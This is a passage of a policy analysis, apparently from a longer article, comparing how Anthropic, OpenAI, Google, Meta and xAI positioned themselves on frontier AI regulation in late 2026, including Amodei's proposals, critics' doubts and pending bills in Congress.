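Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that in September Sacks had told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law or a system of government approval. He thought that product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, already disciplined the companies. He wrote that if they didn't want superintelligence to exist, they could simply agree among themselves not to create it.

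Under that advice, a company that slows down alone loses ground, and companies that agree to slow down together may break the antitrust law that Sacks didn't want suspended. A law that applied to all of them would avoid both problems. Liability is also a poor deterrent against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Amodei wanted regulation in addition to liability, and wrote, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that following the new rules should not protect a company from being sued. This is a costly concession for a developer, and OpenAI had supported such protection in Illinois earlier in the year.

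### Requests that may never become law

Companies can safely ask for strict rules if they expect nobody to write them. It was reasonable to suspect them of this in September and October, when the president was hostile to such rules and Congress was about to leave for the midterm elections. The suspicion became weaker in November. Democrats won sweeping victories, which made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei then asked for more regulation, although he would have had good reason to go quiet if he had been bluffing.

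The election could also explain the October draft. thezvi suspected that Anthropic wanted to use the last weeks of a Republican Congress to override state laws in exchange for modest federal rules, before the new Congress could demand stricter ones. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm makes concessions to avoid a tougher law it expects. But by 30 November Amodei was asking for a federal law that would let states set stricter rules in most areas, which would give up much of what Anthropic would have gained from such a bargain.

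Bullock liked the November essay but didn't believe it. He wrote that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, its own draft, which contained almost none of what Amodei was now requesting. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws in practice, and proposed testing this by writing the bill Amodei described and seeing whether Anthropic supported it.

Anthropic's record is a little better than Bullock's count suggests. It had backed the Illinois audit, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that it broke with other large tech companies over a bill that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. In November Amodei also endorsed three federal bills to tighten export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, as did OpenAI. That endorsement is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept limits, because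 the bills burden Nvidia, equipment makers and Chinese developers rather than Anthropic.

Congress may soon provide the check. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and thought the House could vote on a combined AI package in December. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, had drafted another bill on catastrophic risk with Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Neither bill had become law by 2 December.

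### Google, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions do not represent those of the other frontier developers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction of Amodei's September plan, and on 30 November he endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. He didn't back a particular bill or waiting period. Elon Musk also approved of Amodei's plan in September, while xAI was fighting state AI laws in court. Meta signed the accord but rejected a coordinated slowdown, because Mark Zuckerberg thought each company could decide for itself when to wait.

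So only Anthropic had proposed specific powers for a government to block models and slow their development, and even it had limits.

| Strict term | Who resisted it or left it out |
|---|---|
| A halt to frontier development | Amodei called it "infeasible and undesirable"; OpenAI called continued progress imperative |
| A government order blocking a model without a judge | Anthropic's draft bill |
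| A court order blocking a model | OpenAI's recommendations to California |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days that competitors don't share | Anthropic, which chose 14 days |
| Full freedom for evaluators to publish | Anthropic, for evaluators new to it; OpenAI wants to redact confidential information |
| A coordinated slowdown | Meta |

Some legislators want much stricter rules than any of these companies has proposed. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, questioned Amodei's approach on technical grounds, arguing that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so officials who judge models one at a time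 could approve unsafe ones.

Amodei responded to the idea of a pause by saying that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His own proposal also risks letting them do so, though less than a pause would. He says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, and a 90-day wait after each model could use up a large part of it. He thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and expects tighter export controls to help preserve it.
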